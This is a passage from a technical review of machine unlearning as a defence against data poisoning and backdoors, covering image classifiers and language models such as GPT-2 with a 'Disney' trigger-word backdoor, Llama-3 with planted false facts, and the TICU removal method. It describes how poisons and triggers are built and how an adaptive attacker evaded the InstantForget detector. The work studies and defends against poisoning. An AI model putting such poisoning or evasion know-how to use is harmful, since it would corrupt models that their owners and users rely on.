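Increasing the number of poisons from 750 to 1,000 made little difference to gradient descent or SCRUB, but all four methods did worse with 1,250. Gradient descent reached 86.69% after ten epochs, 2.55 points below retraining, compared with 1.53 points below for 750 poisons. SCRUB's gap after eight epochs grew from 3.68 to 4.97 points. If 1,250 poisons lowered accuracy at least as far as 750 did, gradient descent recovered at least 66% of the lost accuracy and SCRUB at least 33%. The published table labels the middle CFk column 2.5% instead of 2%, presumably a misprint.

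### The methods that made the model worse

CFk and EUk lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.67% to 71.20% and 49.9%, respectively, after ten epochs. Pawelczyk and colleagues interpret this as the two methods making the attack stronger, which is surprising because both train only on clean pictures. Damaged features in the frozen layers can't fully explain the drop, because the classifier had those same layers when it scored 81.67%.

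EUk looks undertrained. Its accuracy was still rising by more than two points every two epochs when the budget ran out, and its learning rates of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ are low for layers that start from random weights. On the noise-poisoned classifier, EUk reached 88.61% after six epochs, so it can restore accuracy within the budget with suitable settings and frozen layers.

CFk is harder to explain because it begins with the poisoned model's last layers. It started at 81.67% and dropped to 68.09% after two epochs on clean data. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales signals in ResNet-18 using averages collected during training. The heavily distorted poisons could have skewed those averages. If the frozen layers kept updating them, clean data would have changed the signals reaching the last layers, which then had to readjust at a low learning rate. Nobody appears to have checked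 this, and an error in the experiment could produce the same pattern.

Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level. Gradient canceling gives the poisons unusually large gradients, which helps explain the collapse. If training had ended exactly at θ<sub>low</sub>, the first step of ascent on the poisons would move the weights in the same useful direction as descent on the clean pictures, but the step would be about 66 times as large as an ordinary one at the same learning rate. The noise-poisoned classifier kept about 85% accuracy after NegGrad+, which fits this explanation.

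It is unclear whether noisy gradient descent belongs in this group. The published table's heading puts it with gradient ascent and NegGrad+ in the 10% column, but the caption and an earlier version's heading list only the other two. The published heading is probably wrong. Noisy gradient descent never trains on the poisons, so their huge gradients can't affect it, and its noise is tiny. It differs very little from plain gradient descent, which reached 87.71%, and it kept about 87% accuracy on the noise-poisoned classifier. Its result against gradient canceling is best treated as unknown.

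### Retraining for the same number of epochs

A full retraining takes 100 epochs, yet the retraining column gives a different accuracy for each budget from 2 to 10 epochs. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that unlearning helps less than "retraining with the same budget", which suggests that, for each budget, they trained a new model from random weights for only that number of epochs.

On this reading, unlearning compares poorly even with brief retraining, not just with the full retrained baseline. An owner could discard the poisoned model and train a new one to 87.04% in two epochs. SCRUB never reached that figure, and gradient descent needed eight epochs to pass it. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "meaningless" in this setting. Measuring an unlearning budget against the original 100 epochs would also be misleading, because 10% of them was enough to train a new model to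 within about a point of a fully retrained one.

This reading may be wrong, because reaching 87% accuracy after two epochs on CIFAR-10 would be unusually fast for a ResNet-18 with ordinary settings. The retrained models may have started from something better than random weights. If so, an owner with only a poisoned model couldn't reproduce the column's results. The ten-epoch figure is a reasonable baseline under either reading because it is close to the 89.9% from the noise experiment. But the claim that retraining is better for the same compute depends on how the experimenters produced the earlier rows.

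### Larger budgets, larger models and subtler poisons

For the indiscriminate attack, the gap between gradient descent and retraining shrank from 3.37 points after two epochs to 1.53 after ten, and it might have shrunk further with more compute. SCRUB's accuracy had almost stopped rising, so extra epochs with the same settings would probably have done little. For the targeted attack, gradient descent had made hardly any progress, so its results can't be used to predict the effect of more compute.

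The network and dataset are also small. Geiping and colleagues used their targeted attack on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, and misled a ResNet-18 in 80% of trials by altering 0.05% of the pictures with a pixel limit of only 8. Such poisons are therefore practical at a larger scale, where retraining costs more and unlearning would be more useful to a model's owner. The CIFAR-10 experiments don't show whether the same unlearning methods would fail at that scale.

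The targeted poisoning test used pixel changes that a real attacker might get past a human reviewer, but the indiscriminate test did not. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that it is difficult to generate powerful poisons when pixel changes are limited and the attacker controls so few pictures. With such a limit, the indiscriminate attack might do too little damage for anyone to measure what unlearning repaired, unless the attacker could poison a much larger share of the data.

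## Benchmarks that report partial or full success

In several benchmarks, experimenters give some training pictures false labels, often with a fixed pattern such as a white patch, and some unlearning methods then restore most of the correct answers. Examples include SCRUB, which nearly matches retraining in tests with swapped labels, and the backdoor results in the MUBox benchmark. These results show that approximate unlearning sometimes works on poisoned data, but they don't directly contradict the failures against optimised poisons, because the attacks differ.

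### Patches and swapped classes

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption. For a backdoor, they turned 0.3% of a picture's pixels white in the bottom-right corner (about three pixels in a CIFAR picture) and changed the label to class zero. For what they call interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor affected 500 training pictures, or 1%, and the swap affected 5,000, or 10%, because smaller swaps gave less clear results. They then gave each unlearning method 10% of the corrupted pictures, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, the only step at which every corrupted picture is identified.

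Each method's score was its accuracy on the affected test pictures, measured against the true labels. As expected, retraining scored highest when the forget set contained every corrupted picture.

SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, removed the backdoor at every discovery rate, but only with well-chosen settings. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.52%, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100. SSD failed even on the cat and dog swap, which uses no trigger and no optimisation. None of its settings beat the untreated model there at any discovery rate, including 100%.

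Goel and colleagues examined the ratios that SSD uses to select weights to find the reason. A few weights mattered up to about 800 times as much to the forget set as to the other data for the backdoor, while no ratio reached 200 for the swap. This fits the idea that a few weights link the patch to the label, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many.

The methods that train on the retain set showed the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning the whole network slightly raised ordinary accuracy in both tests and did better than SCRUB on the swap test. SCRUB did better on the backdoor test, but only at high discovery rates and with particular settings. A fifth approach, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original model on everything else. It did poorly in both tests because random answers on patched frogs are mostly wrong.

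SCRUB improved a great deal on PCam, a collection of medical images with only two classes, where moving a model away from the false label moves it towards the true one. When there are ten classes, a model that stops labelling a patched frog as a "ship" can still assign it any of eight other wrong labels.

### Choosing the weights more carefully

*Potion* keeps SSD's approach of shrinking selected weights but changes how it measures their importance. It scores weight *i* by how strongly it affects the length of the model's output vector *f*(*x*), averaged over *N* pictures:

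$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert_2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

An earlier variant of SSD used the squared length. The derivative of a squared length is twice the length times the derivative of the length, so squaring gives more influence to pictures with large outputs and widens the differences in importance between weights. More weights then have an importance near zero on the full training set. Dividing by such a small number can make a weight that the model needs look as if it served only the poison, and SSD then shrinks it.

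*Potion* also chooses the threshold automatically. The search starts with very light dampening and strengthens it by 10% at a time. It stops once the model's accuracy on the known poisons, measured against their false labels, falls below 20% of its starting value. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

The results below are for the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The healing score is the accuracy on patched test pictures as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison.

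| Method | Healing score | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24 | 0 |
| SSD, tuned as in Goel and colleagues | 83.41 | −5.68 |
| SSD with the new search | 87.52 | −3.76 |
| New search and new importance measure | 93.72 | −1.41 |

These figures are averages over discovery rates from 10% to 100%. The best method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, so its score when every poisoned example is known is probably close to the average. That would put it a few points below retraining, which scores 100 by definition in that case.

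The same method, with unchanged settings, also worked on a vision transformer, a different type of network. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 97.28 against a fixed patch, 97.67 against a patch placed in a random corner, and 80.78 against a faint sine wave laid over the whole picture. *Potion* suggests that a pattern mixed into the image is harder to isolate than a separate patch. If so, optimised poisons should be harder still, because their pixel changes differ from picture to picture, leaving no common pattern to remove. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the method scored 70.83 against the fixed patch.

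### Shared patterns and isolated errors

The contrast between patches and swapped classes led Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, to describe corruption by two properties. The discovery rate is the share of the corrupted data that the owner has found. Statistical regularity is how much the corrupted examples have in common. To measure regularity, they recommend the consistency score, which estimates how often a model trained without an example would still predict its recorded label. A patched frog labelled "ship" has a high score if the training set contains other patched "ships", because the model can learn the rule from those. A single frog mislabelled at random has a low score, because no other picture would teach the model that mistake.

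They tested three levels of regularity, each with 1,000 corrupted pictures. The lowest was random wrong labels, the middle one was swapped labels between two classes, and the highest was the patch backdoor. Methods from earlier work did well in some regions and badly in others:

| Method | Works best on | Fails on | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, SCRUB | high discovery rates | low discovery rates, especially with a patch | they relearn corruption left in the retain set |
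| *Potion* | the patch | random wrong labels | isolated errors don't share a small group of weights |
| Gradient ascent | the patch | random wrong labels | erasing scattered errors damages the model |
| Example-tied dropout | random wrong labels | the patch | the network stores the patch rule like any other concept |

Example-tied dropout is a training method, not an unlearning method. It reserves some neurons in each layer for memorising, assigns each training picture a random selection of them, and switches off all the reserved neurons after training. This tends to remove whatever the network learned about only one picture.

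Three of these four failures depend on the kind of corruption and persist at a discovery rate of 100%, so missing information does not explain them. *Potion* had argued that mislabelled pictures are an ordinary unlearning problem once the owner knows them all, because a model that forgets a memorised error will classify the picture using what it learned from similar ones. But when Schoepf and colleagues tried *Potion*'s method on low-regularity corruption, it damaged the network beyond repair. So even an owner who knows every corrupted picture has to know the kind of corruption before choosing a method.

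### Redirecting corruption into new neurons

REM is meant to work across all these regions. Like example-tied dropout, it uses disposable neurons, but it adds them after training, so the owner can apply it to an ordinary model. It has four steps.

1. **Expand.** Add randomly initialised neurons to each layer of the trained network.
2. **Remove.** Push the original part of the network away from the recorded labels of the forget set until its accuracy on them is below 20%. This uses no retain data, so it can't reintroduce corruption, but it harms ordinary accuracy.
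3. **Repair and redirect.** Train the enlarged network on the whole training set, corrupted pictures included. Every picture passes through all the original neurons and a selection of the new ones. Pictures in the forget set share one selection, and each of the others gets a random one.
4. **Discard.** Delete the new neurons and keep the original part.

Step 3 relies on all the known corrupted pictures sharing the same selection of new neurons. The original neurons have just lost the false labels, and training keeps pushing against those labels there, so the enlarged network can fit them most easily through the shared new neurons. It may fit undiscovered patched pictures the same way if they resemble the known ones.

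Let *q* be the enlarged network's current loss on a training picture divided by its loss at the start, and let *r* be the same ratio for the original part alone on a picture in the forget set. With the setting that Schoepf and colleagues used, step 3 amounts to minimising

$$2\,\underset{\text{all data}}{\text{mean}}\,\log(1+q)\;-\;2\,\underset{\text{forget}}{\text{mean}}\,\log(1+r)$$

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, which only makes sense if it is to be maximised.) The first term repairs the network and the second keeps the corruption out of the original part. Step 2 uses only the second term, which adapts negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for language models. Because the logarithm flattens as *r* grows, the push to raise the loss on the forget set weakens once that loss is high, which does not happen with plain gradient ascent.

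Schoepf and colleagues multiply two accuracies, one on corrupted training pictures scored against their true labels and the other on clean test pictures. The table shows percentages for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over the three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates.

| Method | Corrupted pictures | Clean test pictures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 |
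| NPO | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 | 55.50 |
| Retraining | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 |
| SCRUB | 47.09 | 90.71 | 42.69 |
| Bad Teacher | 46.17 | 90.23 | 41.60 |
| *Potion* | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 |
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 |

REM's average of 73 is high, since a network that did as well on the corrupted pictures as on clean test pictures would score about 82. But full identification accounts for only a tenth of each average, so the averages don't show how the methods rank in that case. Retraining comes fourth because it relearns any corruption the owner missed, so REM's lead over it is evidence about partial identification.

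*Potion*'s low rank also comes from averaging. Its method works very well against the patch but badly damages the network on less regular corruption, so its mean accuracy on clean pictures is only 53%. Its rank is also unstable. In a repeat of the CIFAR-10 experiment with smaller selections of extra neurons, it came second with 67.68, behind REM's 76.38.

Redirection seems to contribute less to REM's success than Schoepf and colleagues suggest when they call it essential. When they replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set but kept training against the forget set, the score was still 69.82. Most of REM's improvement over plain NPO, which scored 56.40, therefore came from combining fine-tuning with continued training against the false labels. An owner with a clean retain set needs redirection even less, because it is meant to catch corruption that fine-tuning would bring back.

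These networks had half the usual number of channels, leaving room for the extra neurons. With the full number of channels, REM's score fell to 59.65, though it still came first. Larger networks memorise isolated errors more easily, and the full-size network scored only 13.78 without unlearning. REM took 10.7% of the original training time, close to the 10% limit in the experiments with optimised poisons.

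### Intercepting the trigger without changing the model

Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, cites the failure of unlearning against poison and instead tries to recognise triggered pictures when they reach the model. The method leaves the trained weights unchanged and uses no forget set, so it doesn't remove the influence of any training data.

The owner first runs clean pictures through the network and records their features, the numbers that the last layer turns into a label. If μ is the mean of these features and Σ their covariance, a new picture with features *h* gets the score

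$$s(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

which is large when the features are unusual. Yu sets the threshold so that about 10% of clean pictures exceed it. The method replaces the features of any picture above the threshold with the average features of clean pictures outside the attacker's target class. The owner therefore has to know which class the attacker chose.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10% of its training pictures poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 7.1%, averaged over four triggers. The triggers were a patch, a blended image, a sine wave and a slight warping of the picture. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. Almost all the remaining successes came from the warp, which still worked on 27.7% of pictures.

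A low attack success rate is weaker evidence of recovery here than it would be for a retrained model. The method gives every intercepted picture the same average features, so the classifier gives them all the same label. A patched frog is no longer labelled a ship, but it gets whatever label the classifier assigns to those features, whereas a retrained classifier would still recognise most patched frogs as frogs. When Yu replaced the features of every picture, accuracy on clean pictures fell to 9.8%, as expected from a model that always gives the same answer.

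The defence's success also depends on the network design and the attacker. It worked on six of eight designs, but on the other two it detected only 27.2% and 10.1% of triggered pictures. Yu then simulated an attacker who trains the poisoned model to keep the features of triggered pictures close to those of normal ones. This attack succeeded on 99.6% of pictures despite the defence.

Another of Yu's experiments helps explain why patches are a favourable test. Yu tested a simpler method that compared 5,000 training pictures with and without the trigger, found the main direction in which the trigger shifts a picture's features, and removed that direction. Afterwards the patch still worked on 13.9% of pictures, but the warp worked on 68.3%, the blended image on 88.8% and the sine wave on 94.1%. Removing a direction changes the model's answer only if the fall in the target class's score plus the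 rise in its best rival's score exceeds the original gap between them. For the last three triggers, the change was too small on average.

None of the four triggers is an optimised clean-label poison. The sine wave was originally designed to poison a model without false labels, but it is a fixed pattern that also appears in the test picture. In targeted poisoning, the detector would have to catch an unaltered photograph by its unusual features alone, and Yu did not test whether it can.

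### Why these results differ from the failures

Some of the successes depend on accepting a large loss of accuracy. SSD lost 8.94 points on CIFAR-10, and gradient ascent lost more than 10 in its partial success against targeted poisoning. But accuracy loss can't explain every success, because the improved method in *Potion* lost only 1.41 points and healed more of the backdoor than SSD.

Different standards of success explain more of the disagreement, at least for indiscriminate poisoning. On *Potion*'s scale, the poisoned model scores 18.24 and retraining scores 100, so SSD's score of 83.41 means that it recovered about 80% of what was lost to the attack. Gradient descent also recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to gradient canceling. Although these results are similar, Goel and colleagues describe SSD's as a limited success, while Pawelczyk and colleagues count gradient descent's as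 a failure because it did not match retraining. The difference in standards doesn't explain the results for the targeted attack, which most methods weakened little or not at all.

Methods that shrink or remove a small part of the network handle visible triggers more easily, as the results on swapped classes and sine waves show. Visible triggers matter less for methods that train on clean data, and fine-tuning coped better with swapped classes, which have no trigger, than with the patch. Optimising the poisons is not enough on its own to make unlearning fail, since gradient descent undid most of the damage from gradient canceling, which uses optimised poisons.

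The benchmarks also allowed more training. On CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 steps, 25% of the original 4,000, and in their timings SCRUB took about a third as long as retraining. They reused the original training settings, including a learning rate that *Potion* gives as 0.025, which is 25 times the 0.001 that Pawelczyk and colleagues list for gradient descent. A larger batch size makes the two rates hard to compare directly, but fine-tuning probably moved the weights further in the benchmark. Moving them further could also help against optimised poisons, and testing this would take little compute.

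Better tuning is a more awkward explanation, because the benchmarks' tuning relies on the poisons having false labels. For each test, Goel and colleagues chose the best of 50 settings for SSD and the best of eight for SCRUB, giving equal weight to validation accuracy and to the share of the forget set on which the model changed its answer. *Potion* and REM use a fall in accuracy on the forget set. A model's owner can measure all of this without knowing the trigger or having a retrained model, so the tuning was fair. When the poisons have false labels, these measures are sensible signs of progress. They also give gradient ascent the stopping point it otherwise lacks, which may be why it beat SCRUB in the REM benchmark.

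The same signs are misleading for clean-label poisons, such as subtly altered ships labelled "ship", because a retrained classifier would still agree with most of the labels. If unlearning stops only when the classifier gets 80% of these labels wrong, it will continue until it has damaged the model.

*Potion* shows this on a small scale. About a tenth of its patched CIFAR-10 pictures already belonged to class zero, so the attacker's label for them was correct, as it is for every poison in a clean-label attack. When the stopping threshold was below that share, the method had to make the model fail on these pictures as well, and ordinary accuracy dropped sharply.

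The regularity axis doesn't solve this problem. A model trained without an altered ship would probably still label it "ship", so the image would have a high consistency score, like an ordinary ship. The score doesn't measure the harm, which appears on a different picture, the targeted frog. Against such poisons, REM's second step would train the original neurons not to label hundreds of ships as ships, while its third step would train them to label the roughly 4,250 ships in the retain set correctly. The new neurons might still absorb the hidden pixel changes, but the published results don't test this.

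False labels are therefore the most plausible reason for the remaining gap between the successes and the failures, though the evidence is indirect. The optimised attacks kept correct labels, while the patches and swaps in the benchmarks of Goel and colleagues came with false ones, so these results can't separate the effect of labels from that of optimisation. Testing *Potion* and REM against gradient matching, and against a plain white patch on correctly labelled pictures, would separate the two. Both tests would need a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the model getting the poisoned pictures wrong.

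## Language models trained on poisoned or corrupted text

Pawelczyk and colleagues reported results for six unlearning methods on a language model with a backdoor, planted using falsely labelled texts that contained a trigger word. None of the methods removed the backdoor, even though unlearning has worked best on image classifiers when the poisons also combined false labels with a visible trigger. Later experiments on larger models had more success, but under easier conditions.

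### A backdoor triggered by the word "Disney"

Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 355 million weights on 25,000 IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They added the words "The sentiment of the review is" after each review and trained GPT-2 to predict what came next. The model had to choose from its whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), not from two options.

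The attack follows Wan and colleagues (2023). The attacker picks an ordinary word as the trigger, here "Disney", and gives a false label to every training review that contains it. The word appeared in 355 training reviews (1.4% of the training set) and 58 test reviews. GPT-2 was trained on the poisoned training set for ten epochs, and each unlearning method was then limited to about one epoch to remove the poison's effect.

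Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the false label in two ways. In one passage they flip the label, so that a positive review is labelled negative. Elsewhere the label is the word "Disney". If the labels are flipped, the model has to learn to reverse its judgement whenever "Disney" appears, and even a clean model would give the attacker's answer on the reviews it misjudges, perhaps one in ten. If the label is "Disney", the model only has to learn one fixed answer, which a clean model would almost never give. The attack success rate that unlearning should reach therefore depends on which description is right.

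The results appear as bars, with printed numbers only for EUk, the method that resets the last layers and retrains them.

| Method | Effect on the GPT-2 backdoor |
|---|---|
| GD, CFk | little or no reduction |
| NGD | failed to remove it |
| NegGrad+ | never came close to removing it |
| GA | no improvement like the one on the image classifier |
| EUk | 100% attack success and 0% accuracy |
| SCRUB, SSD | no result shown |

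EUk produced the same two figures after 0.6, 0.8 and 1 epoch. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that resetting the last three layers severely damaged GPT-2's ability to generate text. One epoch on about 24,600 reviews can't replace what those layers had learned in pretraining, the long initial training on general text.

The 100% attack success is probably a result of this damage, not evidence that the backdoor survived. A model that answers neither "positive" nor "negative" has zero accuracy, and its attack success is 100% if every wrong answer on a "Disney" review counts as a success. Pawelczyk and colleagues do judge targeted attacks by the misclassification rate. If success required one particular word, the broken model would have to produce that word for every "Disney" review, which seems unlikely.

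GD and CFk fail because, as with the white patch, nothing in the retain set contradicts the attacker's rule. Every training review that mentions Disney is in the forget set.

The omission of SCRUB and SSD from the "Disney" experiment matters because both methods removed the patch backdoor in at least some of Goel and colleagues' tests on images. Pawelczyk and colleagues had a working version of SCRUB, since they ran it on GPT-2 against a different poison made of random noise. The "Disney" result shows that false labels and a fixed trigger don't make unlearning easy for every method, but it doesn't show that SCRUB or SSD would have failed.

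The measurement is also imprecise, because with 58 test reviews, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Pawelczyk and colleagues cut the text to 128 tokens to save computation, and they note that the attack becomes substantially stronger at 256 or 512. This is likely because the cut removes "Disney" from many longer reviews. Some of the 355 poisons would then have a false label but no trigger, and the backdoor would be weaker than the number of poisons suggests.

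Retraining would take little compute in this experiment too, because the attacker poisoned only the fine-tuning data. An owner could return to the original GPT-2 and fine-tune it on the clean reviews. One epoch would take about as much compute as unlearning, and comparing the two would show whether unlearning had any advantage.

### Corrupted facts in Llama-3

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning can restore knowledge that bad training data has overwritten. The study used 1,051 facts from the Wikidata database about 50 people, such as their birthplaces and occupations. Llama-3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, answered 65.84% of questions about these facts correctly.

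They corrupted the model in three steps.

1. Replace some of the facts with plausible falsehoods, such as a wrong country of birth.
2. Have GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. In most versions, the passage also contains 5*k* true facts about unrelated things, with *k* between 1 and 5.
3. Continue training Llama-3 on these passages for five epochs.

The forget set consisted of all the corrupting passages, so the experiment tests unlearning when every corrupted example is known. However, the passages contained no trigger, and no attacker optimised them. The retain set was general web text chosen to contain no information about the 50 people, so the unlearning methods could recover the true answers only from the corrupted model.

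Rezaei and colleagues compared gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), and a KL method that works much like the forget-set term in SCRUB, each combined with training on the retain set. REM uses a version of NPO adapted for images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| *k* | Corrupted model | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46 | 49.32 | 62.10 | 63.12 |
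| 1 | 50.71 | 42.17 | 45.16 | 64.92 |
| 2 | 49.35 | 32.73 | 41.80 | 62.80 |
| 3 | 50.36 | 34.85 | 47.52 | 63.95 |
| 4 | 45.72 | 35.29 | 41.95 | 63.41 |
| 5 | 44.45 | 38.03 | 44.65 | 63.91 |

When the passages included unrelated facts, NPO regained between 82% and 94% of the lost accuracy. Gradient ascent made the model worse every time.

### Suppressing a wrong answer and restoring the right one

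Gradient ascent did stop the model from giving most of the false answers. For *k* = 4, Rezaei and colleagues took the questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model did not, and sorted the answers after unlearning into three groups, shown here in percent.

| Method | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.40 | 20.21 | 6.38 |
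| KL | 39.23 | 49.72 | 11.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.28 | 66.31 | 12.41 |

Gradient ascent removed about 88% of the false answers, nearly as many as NPO, but in two-thirds of cases it replaced one error with another. After gradient ascent, the model also got wrong 32% of the questions that both the original and the corrupted model had answered correctly, compared with 4% after NPO. A test that counted only the surviving false answers would miss both problems. For instance, the corrupted model correctly gave Nelson Mandela's birthplace as Mvezo, but after gradient ascent it answered Johannesburg. The corruption had changed Aaron Burr's birthplace from Newark to New York City, and NPO changed it back.

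The two objectives suggest why. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to a word in a corrupting passage, divided by the probability that the corrupted model gave it. Gradient ascent pushes down the logarithm of the word's probability with the same weight however far it has already fallen. NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+r^{\beta}\bigr)$$

and differentiating this gives the push a weight of

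$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 when unlearning starts (*r* = 1). With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the word is a tenth as likely as before. NPO therefore nearly stops once a false answer is no longer the most likely one, and the original answer can become the most likely again if the model still retains it. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the false answer's probability and disturbs other knowledge.

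The models' measured probabilities fit this account. Both methods lowered the probability of the false answers to near its original level. NPO also restored the probability of the original answers, whereas gradient ascent shifted probability to other plausible answers. Rezaei and colleagues do not settle what specifically causes this difference.

NPO's total score overstates how much it restored. Its restored answers and the correct answers it preserved can account for at most about 59 of its 63.41 points, so the rest must come from questions that the original model got wrong. Some of those extra points may be due to chance, because Rezaei and colleagues sampled three answers per question and had GPT-3.5 judge them. GPT-3.5 was right in 94 of the 100 cases they checked by hand, but it also accepted an answer that listed "Native American languages" among those Burr spoke.

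### Conditions that made restoration easier

Rezaei and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) both to corrupt the model and to repair it. LoRA freezes a model's weights and, for each layer, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. The corruption was therefore a small, structured change on top of a clean model, and an unlearning update of the same form could in principle cancel it exactly. Corruption from ordinary pretraining would not have this simple form.

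The corruption also spread beyond the people it targeted. When Rezaei and colleagues planted falsehoods about only half of the 50 people, accuracy fell from 66.31% to 48.66% for that half and from 64.97% to 50.32% for the other half. Llama-3 seems to have acquired a general tendency to answer certain kinds of question wrongly. Undoing that tendency may be easier than restoring hundreds of separate facts. Restoration also depended on how accurately the model had originally answered questions about each type of fact. Facts about citizenship and languages were usually restored, but those about causes of death and awards mostly were not.

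Unlearning also ran for longer, relative to the corruption, than in the GPT-2 experiment. The corruption took five epochs, while NPO ran for three and the other two methods for two. That is 40% to 60% as many epochs, compared with about 10% for GPT-2, though it is still tiny compared with Llama-3's pretraining.

NPO worked much less well on Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. The corruption lowered its accuracy from 51.95% to 35.03%, and NPO recovered only 44% of the loss, bringing accuracy to 42.47%. More training on the false passages also made Llama-3 harder to repair. In a separate experiment with ten epochs of this training, NPO raised accuracy from 50.22% to 58.86%, about 55% of the way back to the original.

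Gradient ascent sometimes helped, however. When GPT-4 wrote the unrelated text first and inserted the false facts afterwards, with *k* = 4, gradient ascent recovered about half of the lost accuracy, KL recovered two-thirds, and NPO recovered 85%. The wording of the corrupted documents can evidently determine whether a method helps or hurts.

These methods fail partly because they try to unlearn all of a corrupted document, including the parts that aren't false. For the original passages with *k* = 4, Rezaei and colleagues tried a forget set of shorter passages that kept the false facts and left out the unrelated ones. This raised KL from 41.95% to 57.67% and gradient ascent from 35.29% to 47.51%, but lowered NPO slightly, from 63.41% to 60.48%. An owner who knows every corrupted document may therefore gain a lot by also finding the false sentences in them, at least with the weaker methods.

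### Corruption that no method reversed

In a harder experiment, Rezaei and colleagues took 3,107 passages based on Wikipedia articles and replaced common names with those of five famous people. Every "John" or "George", for example, became the musician Quincy Jones. Training on these passages lowered accuracy on questions about the five people from 67.28% to 30.86%. When the unlearning methods were given every altered passage to forget, accuracy was 32.41% after gradient ascent, 28.39% after KL and 31.17% after NPO.

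Rezaei and colleagues write that the reasons for this failure are unclear. One possibility is that the renamed passages attach many unrelated events to Quincy Jones but rarely state a false birthplace or occupation that unlearning could suppress. Lowering their probability would then mostly make ordinary sentences less likely and have little effect on the wrong answers that a questioner sees. The original passages, by contrast, stated that a person was born in a certain country, so making them less likely also made that answer less likely.

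Clean-label poisoning of images poses a similar problem because its harm appears on a picture outside the forget set. If this explanation is right, false content in the forget set helps unlearning only when it closely matches the model's bad behaviour. But the test covered only five people, and nobody has yet varied the degree of match while holding everything else fixed.

### Training the model to ignore the trigger

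A classifier can also lose a backdoor's original effect without recovering. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how gradient ascent can redirect a trigger to another class, a problem they call trigger shifting. A classifier computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities *p*. If *L* is the loss against the attacker's target class *t*, then

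$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j\quad\text{for every other class } j$$

Raising *L* lowers the target class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a business article contains a trigger for "sport", and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.90 to sport, 0.08 to world news and 0.01 each to business and science. Gradient ascent then raises the score for world news eight times as much as the score for business, the correct class, so the article will probably end up in the wrong class again.

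Their alternative, abbreviated TICU, inserts the trigger into clean texts and trains the model to treat both versions alike. Let *p* and *q* be the predicted probabilities without and with the trigger, and *h* and *h*′ the model's internal representations of the two texts. TICU minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\bigr]+0.1\,\bigl[1-\cos(h,h')\bigr]+0.05\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2$$

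averaged over the clean texts. The first term preserves accuracy, the next two make the trigger irrelevant, and the last keeps the weights close to those of the poisoned model. For the "Disney" backdoor, TICU would add the word to ordinary reviews and require the same verdict as before. This supplies the contradicting examples that the retain set lacks. However, the owner has to work out what the trigger is, and the method can't be applied as it stands to a poison without one.

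Chapagain and colleagues tested two small text classifiers (BERT and DistilBERT) and three language models with about 7 billion weights (LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2), which they trained with LoRA. The tasks were sentiment, hate speech and news topics. To create each backdoor, they added a trigger to 10% of the training texts from outside the target class and relabelled them as that class. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed phrase or an unusual sentence structure. They compared TICU with gradient ascent, robust gradient ascent (a more stable version), NPO and retraining on clean data.

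For each trigger, the table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. The attack success rate is the share of triggered texts from other classes that the model puts in the attacker's class. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the repaired and retrained models' accuracy on triggered texts. "Rival" means the strongest unlearning baseline in each case.

| Trigger | Attack success, TICU | Attack success, rival | Gap, TICU | Gap, rival |
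|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 9.0% | 9.4% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed phrase | 11.2% | 10.7% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Sentence structure | 38.2% | 33.7% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

(For the fixed phrase, the TICU average treats a printed success rate of 60.30% as a misprint for 6.03%, because the same model had 95.29% accuracy on triggered texts. With the printed value, the average is 14.8%.)

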